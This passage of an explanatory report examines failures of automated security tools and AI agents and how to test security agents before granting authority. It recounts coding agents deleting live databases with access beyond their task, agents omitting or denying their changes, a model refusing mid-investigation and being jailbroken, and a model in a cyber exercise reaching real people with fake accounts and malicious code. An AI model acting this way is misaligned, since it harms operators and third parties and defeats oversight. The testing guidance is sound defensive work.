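On 30 April 2026, Microsoft Defender mistook genuine certificates for malware. DigiCert, a company that issues the digital certificates computers use to check that software and websites are genuine, had just revoked 60 certificates after a security incident. Microsoft quickly released a rule to catch malicious certificates, but it was too broad and also matched DigiCert's root certificates, on which trust in many other certificates depends. Defender deleted some of these root certificates from Windows' list of trusted certificates. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender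 incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, expected a further update to restore them automatically. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that some organisations had by then taken the alerts for a real infection and completely rebuilt the affected systems, which took staff time that restoring the certificates could not recover.

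Perhaps the most instructive failure for anyone considering a security agent happened at Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. On 11 February 2026, Railway updated a system that detects abuse of its platform and stops the programs responsible. According to *Incident Report* (Over, 2026), the update had passed extensive tests on a separate copy of the platform. Railway then ran it in shadow mode, where it identified abuse correctly.

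Railway began enforcing the new rules at 14:33 UTC. Fourteen minutes later, engineers noticed that customers' programs and databases were shutting down. They reverted the change nine minutes after that, but recovery lasted until 18:31, partly because so many services were restarting at once. About 3% of services went down, and the dashboard still listed some of them as active. Railway does not explain why the trial had not revealed the problem. The launch came at most two hours after the trial, so the trial may have missed many kinds of legitimate program. Railway has since promised longer trials on a wider range of programs.

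### Whether the silence means safety

The lack of reported failures by language-model security agents is probably due in part to caution, since an agent without the authority to disconnect a server cannot disconnect one by mistake. Vendors give these agents less freedom than they give their older detectors, and many customers may restrict them further. Coalition, a cyber insurer, describes buyers who hesitate to let software isolate a critical database server on an 85% confidence score because a wrong shutdown costs so much.

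But wrong actions clearly occur without anyone publishing them. Defender may be making hundreds each month, and few have become public. When a wrong action cuts an employee's laptop off from the network for a morning, the employee calls the help desk, and the record stays inside the company.

Companies are sometimes silent about much larger failures too. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account, which took down Railway's dashboard and parts of its network (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Customers' programs that ran outside Google's cloud kept working until their stored network routes expired, then failed as well. Suspending one account had stopped a whole hosting company, and the delay would have made the full damage hard to predict. Google had issued no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage, and Railway could say only that an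 automated action had affected many accounts. US agencies published guidance in October on reporting incidents with rogue AI agents, but it is voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

Catalogues of AI agent failures have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Such failures are unlikely to be harmful 95% of the time. People probably publish the harmful ones and not the near misses.

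The registry offers only weak evidence that requiring human approval for each action prevents harm. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those in which a person had to approve the action. However, only 25 records fall into the approval group, and 23 of those are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. The other two describe events in the field, and both caused harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show an effect of autonomy.

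*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, used different criteria and counted 188 harmful cases without an outside attacker between September 2023 and May 2026. Neither count gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period. The catalogues and the lack of public cases are therefore both poor evidence about whether security agents are safe. The catalogues are more useful for learning how systems fail.

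### McAfee, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

The best-documented failures of security software are older or simpler than today's agents. No language-model agent caused any of the following three.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update to its list of known malware. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the update misidentified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many of its own services, as malware. The mistake was understandable because malware often hides inside that process, as Krebs on Security (2010) pointed out. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and the computers then restarted over and over, according to CraigMarcho (2010) on a Microsoft blog. US-CERT (2010), the US government's computer emergency team, warned that machines became unusable when the software tried to clean the file.

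Many companies distributed McAfee's updates through a central management tool, which appears to have spread the faulty update faster. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that the tool could not undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connection. McAfee told customers not to restart a computer until they had repaired it, and supplied a program that restored the file (ABC11, *McAfee issues manual fix*). Staff had to repair each machine in person, so a large company's recovery time depended mainly on how many technicians it had.

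CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was far larger and came from a software error rather than a false positive. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a small file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July that configured its software on Windows computers to collect data about possible new attack techniques. One program checked such files before release, and another read them on each customer's computer. The checker validated a different set of inputs from the one the reader received. The file passed the check, and the reader then tried to read past the end of its data. Because the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer. SecurityWeek reports that a missing test also contributed to the failure.

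More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the faulty file could not help computers that crashed before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was more or less complete by then.

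Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites, broke part of its own network on 5 December 2025 while defending its customers. Researchers had just disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall examined up to 128 kilobytes of each incoming request, and the company began gradually raising this limit to 1 megabyte to protect more sites that used React. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so staff switched it off through a different system that sends new settings to every server within seconds.

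Cloudflare (2025) explains that staff used a killswitch, built to disable a misbehaving firewall rule quickly. They followed the standard procedure, and the killswitch had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The server correctly skipped the rule. But because of a bug that had been in the code for years, it then looked for the results the rule would have produced and, when it found none, returned an error instead of the web page.

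The change reached the whole network within about a minute of its release at 08:47 UTC. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and normal service returned at 09:12. The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare had suffered a similar outage of more than two hours on 18 November and had not finished building the protections it planned afterwards. It later gave that work priority over everything else, under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025).

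Cloudflare recovered in 25 minutes, while CrowdStrike's customers took ten days, largely because Cloudflare's servers could still receive a correction. Similarly, an agent that wrongly isolates a laptop can release it remotely only if the laptop is still connected to the security service, as Microsoft's isolation feature is designed to ensure. If the agent also disables the network equipment or administrator account that this connection depends on, someone may have to fix the problem in person.

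An automated mistake can also disable the tools that staff need to undo it. In 2025, an automated process at SentinelOne overwrote the company's network settings with ones it wrongly treated as correct. Cybersecurity Dive reported that customers' computers kept running, but their security teams could not open the management consoles. A plan that relies on staff to reverse mistakes works only if those consoles remain available.

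### Two AI agents with access to live systems

Most public cases involving language models come from software development, where people have given agents permission to change the live systems that customers use. Two are particularly relevant, though neither involved a security agent.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

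Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer more access than intended, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the outage was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false", though The Decoder quotes it as saying, more narrowly, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

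The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and Kiro carried it out. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but Amazon's statement does not address whether a competent engineer would have done so. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which puts a second person back into the process. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never made its internal report public, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

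In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the agent was working on a test system when it hit a credential that did not match. It found another access token in an unrelated file, and the token allowed much more than the task needed. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

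Railway, which hosted the database, already gave anyone who deleted a volume from its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its command through Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the interface treated the agent like an ordinary automated script. Railway knew about the difference and had documented it. Another customer had lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the recovery window covered only deletions made from the dashboard.

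PocketOS went without its data for more than a day, until Railway recovered it from its own backups. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Kaya and colleagues found the same pattern in two other cases, in which coding agents deleted live databases at Replit in July 2025 and DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because a copy existed out of the agent's reach.

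The stray token may not have been an isolated case. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models as database agents with limited permissions and planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but in most trials they never came across it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, found it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. The agents mostly read the password after the database had refused a request. Larger models may behave differently, but a security agent will encounter many refusals and credentials during an investigation.

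### What carries over to security agents

The risk of high privilege carries over most directly from earlier security tools to AI agents. Security software needs deep access to catch intruders who also have it, and that access meant McAfee's software could remove a file Windows needed and CrowdStrike's could crash the operating system. A security agent that can disable any account has comparable power over an organisation. As the Kiro case shows, an agent may also inherit this power from whoever started it, without anyone deciding that the agent should have it.

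AI security agents can also repeat a mistake on many machines at once, as earlier tools did. McAfee and CrowdStrike each sent a faulty update to large numbers of machines before anyone understood the problem. The macOS failure at SentinelOne suggests that a security agent could do the same without a faulty update, because Apple changed the software on many computers at once and the same classifier judged all of them. A staged release would have limited some of these failures, but it cannot stop an outside event from reaching every device on the same morning.

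Poorly separated backups are a danger wherever an agent can delete data or change storage. In the PocketOS case, the interface that let the agent act also held the backups, as George Gerchow observes in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026). An agent that can only isolate laptops does not pose this risk, but one that cleans up after ransomware might, because the intruder's files and the last good copy of the data could be in the same storage account.

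In other ways, these cases are a weaker guide to security agents. An agent limited to a short list of containment actions cannot repeat the PocketOS database deletion, because isolating a device leaves its data intact, but it can still stop a hospital from working. The faults at McAfee and CrowdStrike were also easier to correct than an agent's might be. Engineers could find and replace one bad file, and every computer with that file would behave the same way. A language-model agent varies from run to run, so its operators might struggle to reproduce a mistake or to know that they have fixed it.

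None of the main cases involved an attacker trying to make the system take the wrong action, but security agents face such attackers all the time. An intruder who knows that an agent disables suspicious accounts could try to make the administrators' accounts look suspicious. The public record of accidents gives almost no evidence of how often this would work.

An agent's account of events may also be missing or wrong. In the database experiments, agents left no usable report in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they reached their step limit first. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, they missed or denied the change. Operators therefore need to look for trouble in records that the agent does not write. Some of the signs in the table below come from the incident reports, and the rest are inferences about what an operator would probably have seen.

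| Failure mode | Example | First sign an operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| A bad rule or outside data feed condemns a harmless file | McAfee; SentinelOne, February 2026 | The same detection on many unrelated machines within minutes |
| A legitimate change looks like an attack | SentinelOne and macOS, July 2026 | Detections only on machines that have just had an update or a new tool |
| A rule that passed its trial is too broad in live use | Railway, February 2026 | Healthy services stopping soon after enforcement begins, perhaps while the dashboard still shows them as running |
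| The security software crashes the computer it protects | CrowdStrike | Machines going silent in large numbers after an update, with no detection beforehand |
| An off switch or emergency change triggers a hidden fault | Cloudflare | A jump in errors within a minute or two of the change |
| Disabling one account stops everything that depends on it | Google Cloud and Railway | Failures in services with no obvious link to the account, some of them delayed |
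| An agent uses access that nobody meant to give it | PocketOS | A refused request, then a successful one with a different credential |
| An agent destroys what it should repair | AWS and Kiro | A delete command in the log of a repair task |
| The mistake disables the means of undoing it | McAfee; SentinelOne, 2025 | No response to a release command, or a console that will not open |
| An agent omits or misreports its own action | Database experiments | A change in the system's logs that the agent's report does not mention |

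## Testing an agent before giving it authority

Few failures of language-model security agents have become public, so an organisation must produce most of the evidence about its own agent. Published benchmarks are a starting point, but nearly all measure whether a model can recognise or investigate an attack. An agent with authority to act without approval must also judge when it knows enough to act and which machine to act against.

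### Why good detection is not enough

In the earlier example of the payroll clerk's 3 a.m. sign-in, an agent may correctly conclude that an intruder has the clerk's password. It must then decide whether to disable the account at once or first check whether that night's payroll run depends on it. It must also work out whether the intruder controls the file server or only looked at it. An agent could diagnose the password theft correctly and still take the server offline unnecessarily.

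In the earlier calculation, detection only estimates p. To act well, an agent must also compare p with the device's threshold and judge whether another log search would change the estimate enough to justify the delay.

SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises Meta's CyberSOCEval benchmark because it consists of multiple-choice questions, whereas a working analyst has to decide when to stop, escalate or try another path.

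### OpenSec: an attack that continues during the investigation

Barnes (2026), of the company Arc Intelligence, tests this judgement directly in *OpenSec* by having one language model defend a simulated company while a second model attacks it. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to steal it. It can choose between some routes but cannot skip a stage.

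The defender has 15 steps. At each step it can investigate by searching logs, reading an email or opening an alert, or it can act by isolating a machine, blocking an internet domain or resetting a user's account. It ends the episode by submitting a report. The attack continues while the defender works, so every extra search gives the attacker more time. The evidence includes prompt injections, which misled some models far more often than others.

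A fixed program compares the defender's actions with the known facts of the scenario. Only commands count towards containment, so a model gets no credit if its report recommends isolating a machine but it never issues the command. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so an action raises the expected score whenever it is more than one-third likely to be correct. This is the earlier formula with C = 0.5 and L = 1. Each step loses 0.1 points, so five more steps of investigation lose as many points as one wrong containment. The penalty for wrong actions is capped at 1 point for each type of action, so a third wrong isolation loses no further points.

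A model that never contains the attack gets no points for containment but is not penalized. Barnes chose this scoring to expose models that act too readily. Even so, the total score is a poor guide to whether an agent is safe. In a version of the paper dated 3 February 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest total of four models despite taking a wrong action in 97% of its episodes.

Barnes later published results for eight models, each over 40 episodes, in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). The first two columns of figures below are Barnes's, and the last two are simple calculations from Barnes's data.

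| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, among episodes where the model acted | Containment actions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 69% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 83% |
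| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 59% |

According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted. The models' mistakes were the extra actions they took. GPT-5.2, for example, tended to isolate the machine the attacker would typically move to next and to block harmless billing and human-resources sites.

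The published false positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one wrong action. If GPT-5.2 isolates the right machine, resets the right account and blocks one harmless site, the whole episode counts as a false positive. Its rate was 82.5%, or 33 of 40 episodes. Barnes also reports a "blast radius", defined here as the ratio of wrong containments to correct ones, which was 0.45 for GPT-5.2. That is about two correct actions for every wrong one, or a precision of 69%. This ratio does not support Barnes's claim that an agent with an 82.5% false positive rate creates more incidents than it resolves.

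Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, so Barnes is wrong to describe the models as acting in episodes that they "should have left alone". OpenSec therefore also cannot show how a model behaves when nearly every alert is false. Precision would probably be much lower under those conditions.

Much of the reason Sonnet 4.5 looks far more restrained than GPT-5.2 is that it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. The attacker reached the theft stage in all 15. Sonnet 4.5 made a mistake in 18 (72%) of the 25 episodes where it did act. Kimi K2.5 shares the lowest published error rate, but it was wrong more often than GPT-5.2 when it acted.

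Which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. GPT-5.2 took a wrong action in 33 episodes and always contained something. Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 18 and never acted in another 15, so it also failed in 33. If an uncontained attack does as much harm as an episode with a wrong action, the two models tie. GPT-5.2 is better if the attack does more harm, as it might on a network of office laptops, and Sonnet 4.5 is better if the wrong action does, as it might on a hospital ward. This comparison ignores speed, which favours GPT-5.2. On average, it first contained something at step 4, while Sonnet 4.5 did so at step 10 or 11.

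Barnes's most useful measure for a buyer may be how often a model retrieved trusted evidence about a target before containing it. GPT-5.2 did so in only 37.5% of its containments. All eight models began with nearly the same searches in every scenario, and Barnes infers that they were following procedures learned in training. That is plausible, although a good analyst would also start with the logs, the alert and the email. The scoring may also be too strict in places. Isolating the machine an intruder is about to reach can be a sensible precaution if disconnecting it causes little disruption, but OpenSec gives every wrong containment the same penalty.

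### How far to trust the OpenSec figures

With only 40 episodes, Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of 45% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 60%. The effective sample may be even smaller, because Barnes lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty level used, so each model was probably tested on some of them twice. The February paper gives 97% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 82.5% and 45% in the later results. Those gaps are larger than many of the differences between models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

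The test settings may also have made the models perform worse. OpenSec (2026), the project's leaderboard page, lists a limit of 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) per response and no request for extended reasoning, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no extended reasoning. A company deploying an agent would probably let it reason for longer, which might reduce hasty actions. Barnes also tested no human analysts, so nobody knows whether a person given 15 steps would have done better. All the scenarios follow one kind of attack, which starts with phishing and ends with data theft.

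The newest models with published OpenSec results seem to be Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026, and developers have released several generations since. The published results show no obvious trend. Sonnet 4.6 made a mistake in about twice as many episodes as Sonnet 4.5, but it checked trusted evidence before 72% of its containments, up from 39%, and its actions were slightly more precise. A model can identify the attacker reliably and still act against the wrong machines. That finding is the most likely to last, and any buyer can check it on a current model.

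### What other benchmarks add

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on 25 investigations drawn from training sites for analysts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about 82% of the questions right in an average investigation, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. Partial success is risky for an agent that acts, because one mistake can lead to others. For instance, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from network traffic got the later questions about that file wrong.

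The same team gave four models 135 alerts to sort into real attacks and false alarms. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in the other. However, 41% of the alerts were real, a far higher share than most SOCs see. The team also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, because GPT-5 otherwise stopped some investigations with policy errors. An agent that refuses halfway through a live incident leaves the attack running, so buyers should test for refusals as well as wrong answers.

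*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) set a much harder task by removing the alert. Five models had to search between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records for malicious events, with no hint of where to look. The best model, Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the events on average. Chona and colleagues consider finding at least half the events for every attack tactic the minimum for unsupervised use, and no model met that standard.

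This result is less damning than it looks for an agent that only does containment, because one attack leaves many events and a defender may need just a few of them to find the compromised machine. Most security agents also start from an alert. Ambuj Kumar, who is chief executive of the security vendor Simbian according to CIO Influence, has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough. The benchmark is still good evidence against assuming that an agent will notice an intrusion that no detector has flagged.

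*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the later stages of incident response. The researchers gave 23 models copies of the disks from 10 compromised cloud servers, together with the alerts, and asked for a report and a repair plan. Opus 4.7 scored highest at 72.4%, and no model found every problem on a server and planned a fix for each. All the models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs, by almost 35 percentage points in GPT-5.5's case. They tended to propose the obvious first fix and omit the rest, which could leave the intruder a way back in. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores don't show whether following one would have broken the server. The results do support requiring human approval for eradication and recovery, where a few minutes' delay matters little.

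More recent models do well at answering questions about an incident. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models with 31 questions about two simulated attacks in a public set of logs, and Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. A larger budget did not reliably help. With double the budget, DeepSeek v4 Flash made hundreds more tool calls, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

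Kassianik and colleagues then took away the logs and every other tool. From the questions alone, Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, while Claude Fable 5 earned 15%. The logs have been public since 2017, so some models may have learned the answers in training. A vendor that quotes a score on public data should also report its model's score without access to the evidence.

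The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, let the defender act. They run on CybORG, a network simulator in which attacking and defending programs compete. Their scoring has penalised defenders both for losing machines to the attacker and for the disruption caused by restoring a machine, so unlike OpenSec's, it penalises missed attacks. But the programs see a tidy summary of the network's state, without the messy logs and attacker-written emails that a language model would have to interpret. Barnes draws the same contrast between CybORG and OpenSec.

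| Test | What the agent works from | Can it contain anything? | Does the attack continue meanwhile? | Is there a cost for missing an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSec | Simulated logs, alerts and emails | Yes | Yes | Only the points forgone |
| Jajodia and colleagues, alerts | Recorded network traffic | No | No | Yes |
| Chona and colleagues | Recorded Windows logs | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Copies of disks, with alerts | No, it writes a plan | No | Yes |
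| Kassianik and colleagues | Recorded logs | No | No | Only the points forgone |
| CAGE challenges | A summary of a simulated network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these tests combines realistic evidence, mostly harmless activity, the power to act and penalties for both kinds of error. An organisation has to create a test that does on its own network.

### What a clean trial proves

The 3 ÷ n rule of thumb comes from a short calculation. Suppose an agent makes n containments during a trial and all of them turn out to be correct. If its true error rate is e, and the actions are independent and equally risky, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

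(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, and therefore:

e ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent that has taken 30 actions without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as about 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1%, the rate implied by Microsoft's 99% precision, takes 300 actions without a mistake. One mistake raises the requirement to about 475 actions, and two raise it to about 630. An agent that contains two devices a week would need nearly three years to complete 300 actions.

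GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alarms in the alert-sorting test, but by the same rule, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3.75%. If a SOC receives 100 alerts for each real attack, a model with that false positive rate would wrongly flag three or four harmless alerts for every attack it caught, so its precision would be only about 20%. GPT-5's true precision may be much higher, but 80 alerts are too few to establish that.

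Each kind of device needs its own count, because the overall bound can be low even when few tests covered the devices where a mistake could do the most harm. If a hospital's 300 clean containments include only six on medical equipment, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% overall but about 39% for that equipment. (The 39% comes from the exact formula, since the shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.)

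The results of an agent's actions are often not independent of each other. Three hundred error-free actions in June would not have predicted SentinelOne's false detections after the macOS update in July. An organisation learns more from 300 actions spread over several months, different departments and a few major software updates than from 300 in one week.

Adaptive attackers cause a deeper problem because they do not choose their inputs at random. If one in 10,000 possible situations would make an agent disable the wrong account, a trial of 300 random cases has about a 3% chance of including one. An intruder who buys the same product can search for such a situation in private, then reproduce it on a customer's network whenever it is useful. The 3 ÷ n rule therefore bounds accidents under ordinary conditions, but no number of days without an error can bound what a determined opponent can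 cause.

### Running the agent in shadow mode

In a shadow-mode trial, the agent keeps all its read-only tools. The organisation replaces the tools that can change something with a recorder, which logs the time, the target, the proposed action and the evidence so far. Analysts handle the same alerts as usual. They should not see the agent's verdict until they have reached their own, because people who see a confident answer first tend to agree with it.

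Afterwards, reviewers compare the two and investigate the disagreements. They can count correct and wrong containments for each type of device and measure how much sooner the agent would have acted. That time saving helps them estimate L, the extra loss from waiting, for this team.

Missed attacks are harder to count. Reviewers could check a random sample of the alerts that the agent closed as harmless. If they check 500 and find no real attacks, the 3 ÷ n rule implies that up to 0.6% of the closed alerts could still be real. For an agent that closed 100,000 alerts, that would be up to 600 missed attacks. A red team, people hired to imitate intruders, can test for misses more efficiently by carrying out known attacks during the trial and seeing which ones the agent catches. This also helps in months with no real intrusions.

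Shadow mode cannot show what happens after an action because it records the agent's decisions without carrying them out. If the agent decides to isolate a laptop, the laptop stays connected, and the agent's next log search shows it still exchanging files with a server. The agent may conclude that the isolation failed and propose disabling the user's account, which it might not have done in live use. Reviewers should therefore give most weight to the first action in each case and treat later ones with caution.

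A shadow trial should run for much longer than Railway's did and include month-end payroll, the day when the organisation installs software updates, and at least one weekend of emergency maintenance, because harmless activity looks unusual at those times. Even a trial that long won't show which services would have stopped, so someone also has to ask the owner of each machine what would have happened if the machine had lost its connection.

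### Replaying past incidents

An organisation can test an agent by replaying logs from its own past incidents and false alarms, in the order they arrived and without anything the analysts learned later. Real attacks are rare, so replay gives the organisation more cases to test, and it can compare the agent's decisions directly with what the staff did at the time. It can also run the same cases again whenever the vendor changes the model.

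Tests need repeating because a product can change while its name stays the same. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on the same investigations in July 2026, and its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. OpenAI had verified their account between the two runs, but the researchers could not tell whether that caused the drop. An agent's behavior can also vary between runs when the product has not changed. Jajodia and colleagues saw models use different commands on similar questions even with settings meant to make their output identical, and one wrong command could alter the final result. Testers should run an agent on each past incident several times and count a case as a failure if the agent isolates the wrong server once in five attempts.

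Two additional tests make replay more informative. The first is to replay each incident with the malicious events removed and nothing else changed. If the agent still isolates the same machine, it probably does so by default, as Barnes suspects GPT-5.2 does. The second is to withhold the logs and ask the agent what happened. An accurate answer suggests that the incident, or a published account of it, was in the model's training data.

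Replay is also limited because a recorded attacker can't react to the agent, so the attack continues even after the agent would have cut the connection. The archive contains only incidents that somebody discovered, which are probably the easier ones to detect.

### Causing faults on purpose

Shadow mode and replay mostly show how an agent behaves when its tools work. Many of the failures in the previous section began when something around the system broke, so testers should break things deliberately, on an isolated copy of the network or on machines the organisation can do without.

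Testers could delay the log feed by ten minutes, or make the isolation command report success without doing anything. They could also mark a harmless file as dangerous in the reputation feed, as happened to SentinelOne in February 2026, and then install that file on a hundred test machines. A well-designed agent should pause and call a person after the first few identical detections. An agent that isolates all hundred machines has failed the test, even if each decision looked reasonable on its own.

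Testers should also refuse the agent permission for something it tries to do and leave an administrator's password where it is likely to look. The agent passes this test if it reports the refusal and stops, instead of using another credential as the PocketOS agent did.

Testers should also try the off switch on every type of action, both during an action and between actions, because Cloudflare's killswitch failed on a type of rule that nobody had tried it on. They should check that when the main management console is down, staff can still stop the agent, find out which actions it has completed and reverse them.

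### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

Fault tests cover only faults that someone has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the search for possible faults more systematic. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. The Entra ID lockouts fit this description because every step after the initial logging mistake seems to have worked as designed.

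STPA has four steps. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. Next, it identifies how each command could be unsafe. Finally, it works out what could cause each unsafe command and what would prevent it.

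For the third step, STPA provides four standard ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "isolate this device", a hospital might fill them in like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | A laptop stays connected while ransomware spreads from it |
| The agent gives it when it causes harm | The only computer that can release urgent blood-test results loses its connection |
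| The timing or order is wrong | The agent isolates the backup server after the intruder has deleted the backups |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The isolation expires while the intruder's malware is still running |

For the computer that releases blood-test results, the loss is harm to a patient, and the hazard is that doctors cannot get urgent results. The team defines the unsafe action as the agent isolating that computer while urgent samples are waiting and no other computer can release their results.

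The team then looks for causes. A technician may have replaced the computer on Friday, leaving the new one listed in the inventory as an ordinary office laptop. An outside engineer may connect at 2 a.m. to repair a blood analyser, and the connection looks like an intruder's. The isolation command may time out, prompting the agent to disable the laboratory's shared account as well. When the results stop, laboratory staff may ring a help desk that has no power to lift the isolation.

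Each cause leads to a requirement and a test. For example, the hospital could forbid the agent from isolating any computer whose role nobody has confirmed. To test this, it would connect an unlabelled computer, replay the engineer's late-night session and check that the agent asks for help. The last cause would not have shown up in a benchmark or been fixed by a more accurate model. To deal with it, the hospital could give the help desk a direct line to someone who can reconnect the computer, then time a practice call.

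STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot replace trials. Its results also depend on who takes part. The SOC may not know that only one computer releases blood-test results, but the laboratory manager could point this out right away.

### Behaviour that appears only under realistic conditions

Some behaviour appears only when an agent is connected to the outside world. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

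In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No harm resulted. These actions could not have happened in a sealed test network, where the model would have had no outsiders to reach. A short test might also have missed them. If every run carried the same 21% risk of misbehavior, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing none.

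Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

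The model had been told to attack, so the case is weak evidence about how often a defensive agent would exceed its limits, but it is stronger evidence against relying on an agent's own statements about what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. A security agent's final tests should give it the same accounts, tools and network connections it will have in service, with barriers outside its control to block any action that would reach real people or systems.

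## Sorting response actions by harm and reversibility

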